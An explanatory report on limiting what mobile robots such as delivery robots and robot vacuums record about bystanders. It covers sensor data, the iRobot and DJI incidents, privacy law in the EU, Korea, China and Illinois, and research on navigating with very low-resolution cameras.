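# Limiting what mobile robots record about bystanders

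## What do robots record about people who never agreed to it?

A mobile robot is a machine that finds its own way through places where people live, work and walk. Delivery robots carry restaurant orders along city sidewalks, robot vacuums clean floors, and the company 1X takes orders for a humanoid that does housework. These machines steer by cameras, lasers and other sensors, and a sensor good enough to stop a robot from hitting someone's legs will usually record something about that person. Engineers who want to limit this have to work out how much of the record the robot needs and where they can discard the rest.

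A *bystander* is a person within range of a robot's sensors who has not agreed to be recorded. Bystanders include strangers on a sidewalk, a dinner guest, a plumber, or the owner's small child. Customers are a less clear case. *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* (Heather, 2026) reports that two customers in Chicago have sued the delivery companies Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics over alleged scans of their faces and hands. Both companies dispute the allegations.

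Most recording of bystanders is *incidental capture*, a by-product of sensing that the robot needs for another purpose, such as avoiding obstacles. When a delivery robot detects a man crouching in its path to tie his shoe, it also captures a picture of him that the company doesn't want.

*Data minimisation* means collecting, sharing and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. A robot needs only a distance measurement to avoid the man with the shoelace, and that measurement is useless a second later. But a purpose like "improving our software" could justify keeping his picture for years. An operator that states its purposes broadly enough can keep nearly everything and still claim to minimise data.

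### An invented delivery robot

A single example helps to keep the arithmetic honest. Imagine a sidewalk delivery robot, which no company makes, with a camera 640 pixels wide, a focal length of 600 pixels and a working day of 14 hours. Focal length sounds odd in pixels, but it makes the sums easy. An object's width in the image is

pixels = 600 × (width in metres) ÷ (distance in metres)

A face about 15 centimetres wide covers 30 pixels at three metres and 90 pixels at one metre. At three metres the frame covers a width of 3.2 metres, enough for most sidewalks. Even at one frame a second, the robot would take about 50,000 pictures in a 14-hour day, and a camera that feeds a steering system runs many times faster.

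### Where one picture goes

Suppose a woman and her son walk past this robot at 8:40 one morning, three metres ahead of it. The robot's sensor turns the light from them into a grid of numbers, which nobody can view as a picture yet. Limiting the detail that the sensor itself records is called *capture-time minimisation*. It is the most thorough option, because a coarser sensor, or one that measures only distance, never records the woman's face.

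The frame then stays in the robot's working memory, perhaps for a fraction of a second, while software looks for obstacles. Only that software, and anyone who has broken into the robot or plugged a cable into it, can read the frame. To steer, the robot needs only a description such as "half a metre wide, three metres ahead, moving left", and the software can overwrite the frame once it has worked that out.

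This only helps if the software runs on the robot. Ecovacs, which makes the Deebot vacuums, said in a 2020 post on the TensorFlow blog that it ran its software that way for privacy. A reader quotes the post in a comment under Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*. As that title suggests, processing on the robot does not stop a company from also keeping a copy of the data.

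Operators often save frames to a log on the robot so engineers can later find out why it stopped or swerved. The log is the first *export* of a bystander's image. An export is any data that leaves the robot's own trusted software, whether it goes to a log, a cloud service or a person. A mechanic can read the log, and so can someone who steals the robot. Engineers could save the list of obstacles instead of the picture. They could also set a short *retention period* (how long the operator keeps data before deleting it) or apply *redaction*, which means finding people in recorded data and blurring, filling or replacing them.

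When the robot uploads its log, encryption in transit keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the server normally holds the key. The operator's staff can therefore see the bystanders the robot recorded, as can anyone whose login the server wrongly accepts. To limit what they can see, the robot can redact the log before uploading it or send a map without pictures.

If the robot gets stuck at a kerb, a *remote operator*, a person who watches through its sensors or steers it from elsewhere, may see the woman live. Home robots can have remote operators too. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes how a 1X employee in a headset looks through the cameras of the company's Neo robot to help it with harder chores. The operator company could blur people in the stream, or open the stream only when the robot signals that it needs help.

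The company sends some frames to human labellers, who outline and name objects so that a machine-learning model can learn to recognise them. Labellers often work for a contractor in another country. The company can choose frames without people, or crop and redact the others before sending them. Engineers then add the labelled frames to a training set, which they copy and reuse for years. Deleting a bystander's picture from the set does not undo training that has already used it.

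Third parties are the last to get the recordings. They include business partners, police officers who request delivery-robot footage, hackers and strangers on social media. By then the operator does not know how many copies exist, so it can remove very little.

Removing details about the woman at an early step protects her at every later step. Later removal doesn't affect copies already made, so a company that blurs her face for the labellers may still have the sharp original on its server. The drawback of removing details early is that nobody can recover them, even when an accident investigator has a good reason to want them.

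### What each sensor gives away

Faces get most of the attention, but the other sensors pick up a good deal about a person too.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can reveal about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness | Face, clothes, gait, body shape, companions, what they are carrying or doing |
| Depth camera | Distance to each point in the picture | Height, body shape, posture, gait; at close range, the relief of the face |
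| Lidar | Distance, from the return of laser pulses | Position, speed and outline; height and gait if the points are dense enough; the layout of a home |
| Microphone | Sound | Voice, words, accent, and the presence of people out of the camera's sight |

Brittany Postnikoff, a security researcher, lists facial structure, height and voice patterns among the biometric data a robot might collect, in Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, adds details that identify someone only in combination, such as a street address and a time, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Neighbours could probably recognise a grey silhouette that leaves the same front door at 7:50 every weekday. Identifying people in redacted or reduced data is called *re-identification*, and Relford warns that some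 risk of it remains in images and video even after the best anonymisation.

Recording a person's face is riskier for them than recording their gait. Researchers have trained software to tell people apart by gait, from video and from lidar, but the software needs an earlier sample of the same person's walk to compare with, and named recordings of gaits are much rarer online than named photographs of faces. Voices fall somewhere in between. Hiding the face therefore removes the easiest route to a name, but an operator that sees the same people day after day could still build up its own samples of how they walk.

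Microphones also pick up sound from around corners. In one of the scenarios that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put to families in *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, a woman dictates a to-do list aloud at night while a household robot rolls down the hallway to collect the bins. The robot's long-range microphones are on because it has to hear commands.

### Why a camera on wheels is different

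A robot goes where people are, including the bedroom, while a fixed camera sees one place and people can learn where it is. In a passage reproduced on the research site beSpacific, Dennis Giese, who studies the security of robot vacuums, says that the machines carry powerful sensors and drive around the home, and "you have no way to control that".

The families in the study by Li and colleagues wanted that control back. The researchers brought 36 people from 15 households into a mock living room with a Temi robot, which a researcher steered, and asked them to mark on their own floor plans where such a robot could go. The participants' designs included limits by time of day, physical covers for the cameras, and motion sensors in place of cameras for routine work. The group was small, 14 of the 15 households included someone with a four-year degree, and what people want in a lab may differ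 from what they would accept at home. The study's larger limitation for bystanders is that every participant belonged to a household that would share the robot. Participants also suggested personal profiles, which don't help visitors who lack one.

Robots also pass close to people. The example robot gets ninety pixels across a face at one metre, while a camera with the same optics on a lamp post ten metres away would get nine.

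A robot's logs can also link the places a person goes. If the example robot stores its position with each frame, two weeks of logs could show the same woman leaving her house, at the bus stop and outside a clinic. No single fixed camera in that neighbourhood would have recorded her in all three places, and a fleet of robots covers far more streets than one robot can in its 14 hours.

A shop with security cameras can post a notice at the entrance, and customers who object can choose not to go in. Postnikoff and Relford both recommend such notices for robots, which makes sense in an airport or a mall. But a sidewalk has no entrance where a notice could be posted, and, as Relford observes, the robot can start the encounter.

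Even indoors it can be hard to learn who is responsible for a robot. In 2019 Postnikoff followed an assistance robot around Incheon airport in South Korea, and later found no privacy policy for the robots on the websites of the airport or LG, which had built it. A logo on the casing isn't proof either, since anyone can order stickers. As a fallback, she suggests a button on the robot that explains its sensors and lets people opt out of what it has already collected, but she concedes that the robot may hold a great deal about them by the time they press it. Relford suggests lights that show when a camera is running, but a bystander who notices them can only walk away. Notices are worth having, but on a public street they can't replace recording less.

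### Two robot vacuum cases

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures from robot vacuums had ended up on social media. Excerpts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describe household scenes shot from floor level by development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7. One series showed a young woman on the toilet. Another picture showed a boy of eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, his face clearly visible.

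The pictures had followed almost exactly the path described above. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023), Eileen Guo, who reported the story, traced them from test users' homes to iRobot's servers, then to the labelling company Scale AI, and then to gig workers in Venezuela. The workers posted at least 15 images to Facebook and Discord groups, mostly, according to Guo, to get help identifying unfamiliar objects. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI.

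The company defended itself by citing consent, saying that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed agreements and whose robots carried a sticker about video recording. It also told Marketplace that the retail J-series robot immediately deletes any image in which it detects a person. That safeguard, which the test robots lacked, protects only the people the software detects.

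The agreement for iRobot's Roomba testers let one person consent for everyone in the house, as the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn pointed out. Nearly a dozen testers came forward, and several shared their agreements, for MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The agreement allowed iRobot to use video and images for purposes from fault diagnosis to market research, trade presentations and machine learning, but never stated that people outside the company would look at them. iRobot said it encouraged testers to keep sensitive things, including children, out of the robot's way. People who feel wronged are more likely to contact a reporter, so these testers may not be typical, but even one who thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly objected to a system in which a contractor could export the data.

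Guo recalled a note on the toilet picture with instructions for labellers not to tag it, because it was included only for context. No label depended on the woman's face, so iRobot could have blurred it before the picture left its servers, with no obvious harm to the training.

In the second case, which involved no labellers, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. In early 2026 he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned his vacuum. The servers also accepted it for other people's vacuums. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, it gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones, maps and status data from nearly 7,000 machines in 24 countries.

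A reporter for The Verge, which broke the story, watched a live demonstration in which Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages in nine minutes, according to a repost on Digitpatrox. Each robot was sending a packet every three seconds with its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. He could reach over 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the episode to the principle of least privilege, under which a system grants each user only the access they need.

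DJI gives a slightly different account in *Security and Continuous Improvement*, writing that its own review found the flaw in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and that the company found no evidence of misuse. It released fixes on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal seems to have behaved well, so the known harm is small, but the exposure was substantial and the owners had no way of noticing it.

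The two failures need different remedies. Redacting the Roomba pictures before labelling would have spared the people in them most of the exposure. Better passwords would not have helped, because everyone who saw the pictures before the Facebook posts had permission to. DJI's server did not check access properly, and the only remedies are to fix those checks or to keep the server from ever receiving a viewable stream. Blurring pictures for labellers would not have protected the live feed. DJI launched the Romo 2 on 3 September 2026, and *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the range has mopping arms fitted with lidar.

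## What does the law require robot operators to leave out?

iRobot's testers had at least signed an agreement. Nobody signs anything before walking past a delivery robot, so the law has to settle what the operator may record without asking. The answer depends on where the sidewalk is. In the European Union a company needs a legal reason for each use it makes of a passer-by's picture. South Korea and China have written rules for cameras that move, while in most of the United States a company can film the street for almost any purpose.

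### What European law asks of an operator

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 5, a company may collect such data only for purposes it has specified, and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). The article also requires data minimisation, and the company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The company must be able to show that it complies. Some product and AI laws, however, require companies to keep logs.

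Article 25 requires a company to build these duties into a system when it decides how the system will work, taking account of cost and available technology. Data minimisation also has to be the default setting. The duty falls on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data, rather than on the manufacturer, which chose the camera. A supermarket buying delivery robots would therefore have to ask for coarser sensors or automatic deletion when it orders them.

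The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied these principles to cameras in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). The guidelines don't bind courts, and most of the examples involve shops and car parks, but much of the advice fits robots. Under the guidelines, "safety" is too vague to count as a purpose. Operators should switch off functions they don't need, such as sound recording. They should usually delete footage after a few days, and they need stronger reasons the longer they keep it beyond 72 hours. Irreversible blurring counts as erasure, so an operator could meet a duty to delete by redacting its logs, provided the software finds everyone in them.

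According to the guidelines, the GDPR does not apply to a parking camera that a carmaker has built or adjusted to collect nothing that could identify a passer-by. Capture-time minimisation can therefore take a robot's sensor outside the GDPR too. A robot that records a sharp picture and overwrites it within a second is still covered, because the GDPR counts both recording and deleting as "processing", but the quick deletion makes the recording much easier to defend.

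The GDPR doesn't treat ordinary video of a face as biometric data, but it applies a stricter rule once software measures the face to recognise someone. If a robot stores facial measurements that let it recognise a person again, the company would usually need that person's explicit consent. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose cameras recognise VIP guests. The VIPs have agreed, but the cameras have to scan every guest to find them, so the hotel needs everyone's consent.

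The GDPR exempts what private people do for purely household reasons. An owner whose robot vacuum films the living room is probably exempt, unless it constantly records the street or a neighbour's garden. The exemption doesn't cover a manufacturer that uploads the same footage for its own purposes.

### When can a company film a street without asking?

A company also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent rarely works in public, because a street camera films an unknown number of people and the company could not prove that each had agreed. In the EDPB's view, walking into an area marked with a sign doesn't count as consent.

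Most companies therefore rely on "legitimate interests", which allows them to use data without consent if they pass a three-part test. The EDPB's short summary *Video devices & data protection* (April 2026) restates the test. The company must have a real, current interest that it can state precisely. It must need the data for that interest and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The rights and reasonable expectations of the people it films must not outweigh the interest.

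IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator, applied this test to a moving camera in a 2021 decision about Stockholm's public transport company, SL (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). SL's ticket inspectors wore body cameras that recorded video and sound for the whole shift. Each camera overwrote its recording after a minute unless the inspector pressed a button, which saved the previous minute and whatever followed.

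SL had a real interest in using the cameras, since about 100 inspectors had reported 110 incidents in 2019, most of them verbal. IMY also accepted recording while a threat was under way. But it found the constant one-minute buffer far too long, because it recorded many travellers, including children, who had threatened nobody and needed the trains to get to work or school. IMY wrote that it could have accepted at most 15 seconds in this case. SL had at first called the cameras a test project, but the GDPR has no exemption for tests.

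SL also used the recordings to prove the identity of people it charged for travelling without a ticket. IMY rejected that use, and its English summary, *Unlawful use of body cams in Stockholm's public transport* (2021), suggests still images without sound instead. IMY fined SL 16 million kronor, of which 8 million was for the identity recordings, 4 million for the buffer and 4 million for poor notice.

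IMY's reasoning carries over well enough to try on the example robot, although a robot's camera differs from one on an inspector's chest and IMY limited its 15-second figure to the facts of SL's case.

The company's strongest justification for using a camera is that the robot needs it to steer. Avoiding collisions is a real interest that passers-by share, and a frame that lasts a fraction of a second intrudes very little. The argument is weakest on whether the camera is necessary. If a sensor that never records a face can steer the robot equally well, the company can't claim to need the sharper camera, so the legal argument depends on how well such sensors perform.

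Keeping evidence in case of an accident is harder to justify. The EDPB warns that a dashboard camera must not constantly record the road and the people near it, because a theoretical accident can't justify such a serious intrusion. A short buffer that the robot saves only after a collision is much closer to what IMY was ready to accept. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the example robot covers 21 metres in 15 seconds and 84 metres in a minute, so a one-minute buffer records four times as much sidewalk as a 15-second one, along with the people on it.

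Theft and vandalism can also be legitimate reasons to film, if the company can point to actual incidents in the area rather than national crime figures. But the EDPB's general rule is that a shop's need to film ends at the edge of its premises, and a delivery robot has no premises except the robot itself.

The legitimate interests argument is most likely to fail when the company wants to keep recognisable footage to train its software. Few passers-by would expect that use, it differs from the purpose that justified the camera, and the company would have to explain why footage with blurred faces would not be enough. The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. Its draft of 19 November 2025, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, though they would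 still have to weigh those interests against people's rights.

An operator that passes the test must still deal with people who object. Unless the operator has compelling grounds to continue, the EDPB considers filming identifiable people lawful only if the operator can stop the camera immediately on request, or if it films a restricted area where it can get everyone's approval beforehand. A sidewalk can't meet the second condition because people are entitled to use it. Taken literally, the first condition would let any pedestrian stop a robot that needs its camera to move. Regulators may well accept collision avoidance as a compelling ground, but the EDPB deliberately left that term undefined in its guidelines.

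Objecting afterwards is also difficult. The EDPB expects someone who wants footage of themselves from a busy shopping mall to give the time of their visit to within about an hour. Someone filmed by a robot would have to give a place as well as a time, and often wouldn't know which company to ask. An operator that keeps no recognisable footage avoids the problem because it has nothing to find or hand over.

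### Notice from a camera that moves

SL also disputed when it had to tell people about the recording. Article 13 of the GDPR requires companies that collect data directly from a person to give notice at that moment. Article 14 covers data from other sources, allows up to a month or so, and excuses companies when giving notice would take disproportionate effort. SL argued that Article 14 applied, and a Swedish appeal court set aside that part of the fine, as the camera vendor Celab Communications notes in *Body-worn cameras and legal considerations* (2026).

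On 18 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025). As Pingen (2026) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, the court looked only at where the data came from. It held that filming people means collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing, and that delayed notice would allow hidden surveillance. A company can put the main facts on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The case then returned to Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, which has to decide on the fine.

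The judgment concerned ticket inspectors, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who or what carries the camera. A robot operator in the EU should therefore assume that it must notify people when it films them, and that the difficulty of reaching everyone is no excuse. Telling its customers through an app isn't enough, because bystanders won't see the message. SL printed a privacy notice for each passenger it charged, but that didn't inform the other people it filmed.

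It is less clear what would count as adequate notice from a robot. According to the court's Advocate General, early notice is meant to let people stay out of the filmed area or change how they behave, as PPC Land reports in *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR*. The EDPB wants signs at about eye level that people can read before they enter the area. If a woman and the example robot approach each other, both at 1.4 metres a second, the gap between them closes from six metres to three in about one second. In that time she would have to notice a label on a knee-high machine, read it and cross the road.

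A flag, a light or a large printed symbol would help a little. The EDPB also suggests showing camera locations in mapping apps. A delivery company could publish its robots' routes that way, but few people check an app before a short walk.

### Rules written for moving cameras

South Korea amended its Personal Information Protection Act in September 2023 to regulate mobile cameras. The new Article 25-2 covers cameras on robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, as well as body cameras, according to the law firm Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024). The English text in Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices* bans filming identifiable people in public places for work purposes, with exceptions. One exception lets operators use the act's ordinary legal grounds. Another applies if the operator makes the filming obvious and the person doesn't refuse,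 provided that the filming is reasonable and unlikely to infringe the person's rights unduly.

That second exception treats silence after clear notice as sufficient, which the EDPB does not. The quality of the notice is therefore very important. A decree under the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, requires a light, sound, sign, announcement or something similar that people can easily recognise. Drone operators may post notice on a government website where telling people directly is difficult, but operators of ground robots may not. The exception also depends on pedestrians being able to refuse, so a robot with no staff nearby needs some way to register a refusal.

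Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued a guide in October 2024. Under it, self-driving vehicles should display a filming notice and the company's name on the front and both sides, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. Companies that want to train AI on footage that delivery robots record in public must in principle first mask faces or otherwise make people unidentifiable. European regulators reach a similar result only by weighing interests case by case.

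Korea has since tightened some of its rules on recorded video and moved toward loosening others. A change to its law on self-driving vehicles took effect on 18 June 2026, adding duties to secure and destroy the video the vehicles collect, with penalties for failing to, according to *Korea Updates Video Information Management Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Industry has complained that masked video often trains AI poorly, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *｢개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026). In January the PIPC's chair met six robot and vehicle companies, among them Hyundai and the delivery-robot maker Neubility, to discuss easing the rules (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). In August the National Assembly passed an amendment that creates a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI in the public interest, according to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development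 Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The masking rule for robot footage may therefore gain exceptions.

China's rule depends on whether the data leaves the vehicle. Under trial provisions on automotive data, in force since October 2021, a company that needs to collect personal data about people outside the car to drive safely, and can't get their consent, must anonymise the data before sending it out of the car. It can do this by, for example, deleting frames that identify people or obscuring their faces. The rule deals much less with what the car records for its own use. Engineers can follow it more easily than a balancing test, since they only have to run redaction software before the upload. However, it was written for motor vehicles and may not cover sidewalk robots.

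### Illinois and the Chicago lawsuits

The strongest American law for this purpose, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers only fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. The act also restricts sharing the data and requires companies to eventually destroy it. It doesn't cover photographs, so a company's robot can film faces in Chicago without violating the act, but using software to measure those faces may violate it.

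The two suits against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, filed in Cook County on 9 October 2026, depend on that distinction. The plaintiffs are Mitchell Breidinger, who received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot, and Barry Schain, who received three Uber Eats deliveries from Serve. Both say nobody told them about any biometric collection. According to Oberoi's Chicago Sun-Times report, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, they allege that cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they unlocked the robots. They also allege that Coco shares robot data with OpenAI for AI training, and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies.

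Coco denies having collected any biometric data in Chicago. Serve says that it doesn't use the data to identify people and that its systems aren't designed to create biometric profiles, which leaves open whether its software measures faces for some other reason, such as predicting which way a pedestrian will turn. Both companies intend to fight the lawsuits. The suits were still proposed class actions in the October reports, and no court had yet tested the claims or approved a class.

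Serve Robotics updated its *Privacy Notice* (2026) ten days after the filing. The notice describes the company as a processor, acting on instructions, when it delivers for platforms such as Uber Eats. That description makes some sense for a customer's address but fits a passer-by badly, since she has no relationship with the platform. It would also be hard to say that a company was following instructions if it licensed footage of her for its own profit.

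The complaints allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they pass on sidewalks. If the court decided that a lidar reading of a face is a scan of face geometry, the act would protect those people too, because it isn't limited to customers. Operators can't get written consent from everyone on a sidewalk, so they would have to stop taking such measurements or risk damages. The suits seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. At the lower rate, one violation for each of 10,000 pedestrians would come to $10 million.

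But the cases could easily end without helping passers-by. The companies might win because the customers had accepted terms in an app, or settle by adding a consent screen to it. The court could also accept Serve's argument about identification. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024 in *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in his friends' photos. It held that the act can protect strangers, but ruled against him because Facebook's numerical description of his face could not identify him. The Illinois court isn't bound by that ruling. Even a complete win for the plaintiffs would not restrict ordinary video of the street.

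### The rest of the United States

Bystanders have fewer legal options outside Illinois. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but only the state can enforce them. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, but this mostly helps when an operator breaks a promise, so an operator that promises little faces less risk. California gives residents rights to notice, access and deletion, but lets companies collect most data without asking first.

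The usual privacy claim, intrusion upon seclusion, gives people little protection on a sidewalk. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says that photographing someone walking on a public highway creates no liability, because the person is not in seclusion there. There are good reasons for this rule, which also protects reporters, tourists and people who film the police. But it developed around photographers who took a few pictures, and it fits less well with a fleet of robots that pass the same front door every day and store their location with every frame.

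The law protects sound somewhat more. Federal wiretap law restricts secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one participant consents, and a passing robot is not a participant. Whether two people chatting on a sidewalk can expect privacy depends on the circumstances, but an operator can avoid the question by leaving the microphone off.

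## Can a robot work with sensors too coarse to show who someone is?

A delivery robot loses little without a microphone, but it has to detect what is in front of it. In the European Union, an operator that relies on legitimate interests must show that no less intrusive sensor would do the job. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a robot can navigate a building using very coarse images, particularly if it also measures distance. Those experiments all took place indoors, however, and coarse images protect people much less at arm's length than at three metres.

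### Coarse from the start or shrunk afterwards

Engineers can limit the data a robot captures by using a camera chip with only 16 rows of 16 large pixels, a lens that blurs faces before the light reaches the chip, or a sensor that measures only distance.

Software can shrink a sharp picture until it looks as coarse as one from a coarse sensor, but the robot briefly holds the original in memory. An intruder could copy it there, and a later software update could start saving it. Redaction has the same weakness because it also starts from a sharp picture. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 ways to hide faces, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) treat the choice between protecting people inside the camera and protecting them afterwards as mainly a choice of whom to trust.

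Many camera chips can add neighbouring pixels together before they send anything out, which engineers call binning, so the robot's processor receives only the coarse picture. Software can usually turn binning off again, so it is a weaker safeguard than a chip with only 256 pixels, which can't produce a sharp picture whoever controls it.

### How many pixels does a face get?

The earlier formula for an object's width in the image comes from similar triangles, because light travels in straight lines through the centre of a lens. For a face and any camera it reads:

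face width in pixels = focal length in pixels × face width ÷ distance

The example robot's camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, so a face 16 centimetres wide (used instead of 15 for rounder numbers) covers 600 × 0.16 ÷ 3 = 32 pixels at three metres. Reducing the picture from 640 pixels wide to 32 divides the focal length by 20, to 30 pixels. The same face then covers 1.6 pixels at three metres, but 12 pixels at 0.4 metres.

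| Distance | Face in the 640-pixel image | Face in the 32-pixel image | Gap between the pupils in the 32-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 32 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 1 m | 96 pixels | 4.8 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| 0.4 m | 240 pixels | 12 pixels | 4.7 pixels |

Customers come within 0.4 metres when they bend down to take out their food, and curious children also come that close. A home robot that hands things to people routinely works at that range.

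The last column assumes a typical adult gap of 6.3 centimetres between the pupils, and it matters because researchers measure face resolution by the number of pixels in that gap. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police photographs, one sharp and one coarse, and asked whether both showed the same man. With 30 pixels between the pupils, participants were right 66% of the time. With ten pixels they scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition program, scored 95%. With five pixels participants scored 36%, worse than guessing, presumably because "unsure" counted as wrong. ArcFace scored 27%.

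In the example robot's full picture, a person three metres away has more than 12 pixels between their pupils. A remote operator who has never met them would struggle to match them to a photograph, but software could do it easily. In the 32-pixel picture, software would probably fail with anyone more than about 0.4 metres away.

That margin is uncertain because Merino and colleagues tested only one program, and software trained on tiny faces might work with fewer pixels. On the other hand, they deliberately picked pairs that were hard for the program, and picking one person out of millions is harder than comparing two photographs. With five pixels, the program classified about two-thirds of the pairs of different men as the same person, so an operator that ran face matching on coarse footage could easily accuse the wrong man.

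### How coarse do people want the pictures to be?

In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked people about robot cameras and privacy in two online surveys. The first had 62 participants, with an average age of 27. Two-thirds would not let a robot scan everything clearly in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with a robot capturing clear images of private information. More preferred a camera that captures only coarse images than software that processes sharp images afterwards. The researchers also showed them a face and an identity card at six resolutions. Most accepted 32 by 32 pixels or less as basic protection, but leaned towards 16 by 16 or less when asked what would ensure privacy.

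In the second survey, 149 people judged still images from a robot's drives through rooms such as an office and a living room. Each scene contained a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. Participants saw each scene from more than three metres, from about one metre and from 0.3 to 0.45 metres, at four image sizes per distance. They chose the size at which the picture no longer contained private information, and the size at which the information was still there but nobody could recognise it.

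Participants chose lower resolutions as the robot came closer. For a picture with nothing private in it, the most common choice was 32 by 32 pixels at the longest distance and 16 by 16 at one metre. At the shortest distance, many chose 8 by 8. For a picture in which nobody could recognise the private content, 32 by 32 remained the usual choice until the robot was within half a metre. The odds of a stricter answer were then about ten times as high as at three metres.

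The researchers concluded that a robot should lower its resolution as it approaches, with the user deciding how strict to be. The face-size formula makes it easy to write such a rule for the example robot. Suppose its operator wants no face to be wider than six pixels, roughly half the width at which ArcFace failed. The widest permissible image is then

image width in pixels = 40 × distance in metres

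This rule gives 120 pixels at three metres, 40 at one metre and 16 at 0.4 metres. It must use the distance to the nearest person, so one child beside the robot makes the whole picture coarse. The robot also needs a separate distance sensor to apply the rule. A camera that can switch between 120 and 16 pixels can probably deliver 640 as well, which brings back the problem of trusting a setting.

The surveys are weaker evidence about bystanders. The participants were mostly young adults who looked at images on a screen and never met the robot. The second survey, the only one to vary the distance, offered no size between 384 and 32 pixels, so it doesn't show whether 120 pixels at three metres would have satisfied them. Above all, the rule lets the robot's user choose the level. Pedestrians can't change the robot's settings, so the operator would have to choose a strict level for them.

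### Finding a sofa with 256 pixels

Robots have already found furniture using pictures of only 16 by 16 pixels. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in object-goal navigation, in which a robot has to find a named object and drive up to it. One neural network estimates a larger picture from the original, and another labels each part of that estimate as floor, chair, wall and so on. The researchers trained both networks together, so the first learned to produce estimates that are easy to label, even if they don't look realistic.

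The robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures. If the target's label appears in one of them, the robot centres it and rolls forward 20 centimetres at a time. Otherwise it follows the middle of the floor to a new position and looks again. A trial counted as a success when the target's label filled more than 40% of the picture. This criterion is fairly lenient because it relies on the software's own labels.

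The researchers ran 40 trials, starting the robot in the corridor or the room, with a sofa, a chair, a table and a painting as targets. The robot succeeded in 34 trials (85%) with 16-by-16-pixel pictures and in 37 (92.5%) with full-resolution pictures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two other methods that also used 16-by-16-pixel pictures succeeded in 62.5% and 65% of trials.

In a larger test of labelling alone, coarse pictures made the labels less accurate. Researchers score such software by overlap. For each kind of object, they divide the area where the label and the correct answer agree by the area that either covers, then take the average. On a standard set of indoor photographs, the group's method scored 0.31 from 16 by 16 pixel pictures, against 0.42 for the best program with sharp ones. Ordinary programs trained on sharp pictures scored 0.07 or less on the coarse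 ones, so an operator can't switch to a coarse camera and keep the same software.

Huang and colleagues don't say which of the four objects caused the failures, but they show that the weaker methods labelled the target in one picture and lost it in the next. Their own method also drew the edges of objects poorly, which matters little for driving up to a sofa but would matter a lot for picking up a cup. In the example robot's 32-pixel picture, a cup eight centimetres wide and half a metre away covers fewer than five pixels, too few to place a gripper on the handle. None of the group's experiments involved manipulation, so they support using coarse cameras to find things but not yet to handle them.

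The robot in these trials took sharp pictures and shrank them. The results show that 256 clean pixels can be enough, but a real 16 by 16 sensor would add noise.

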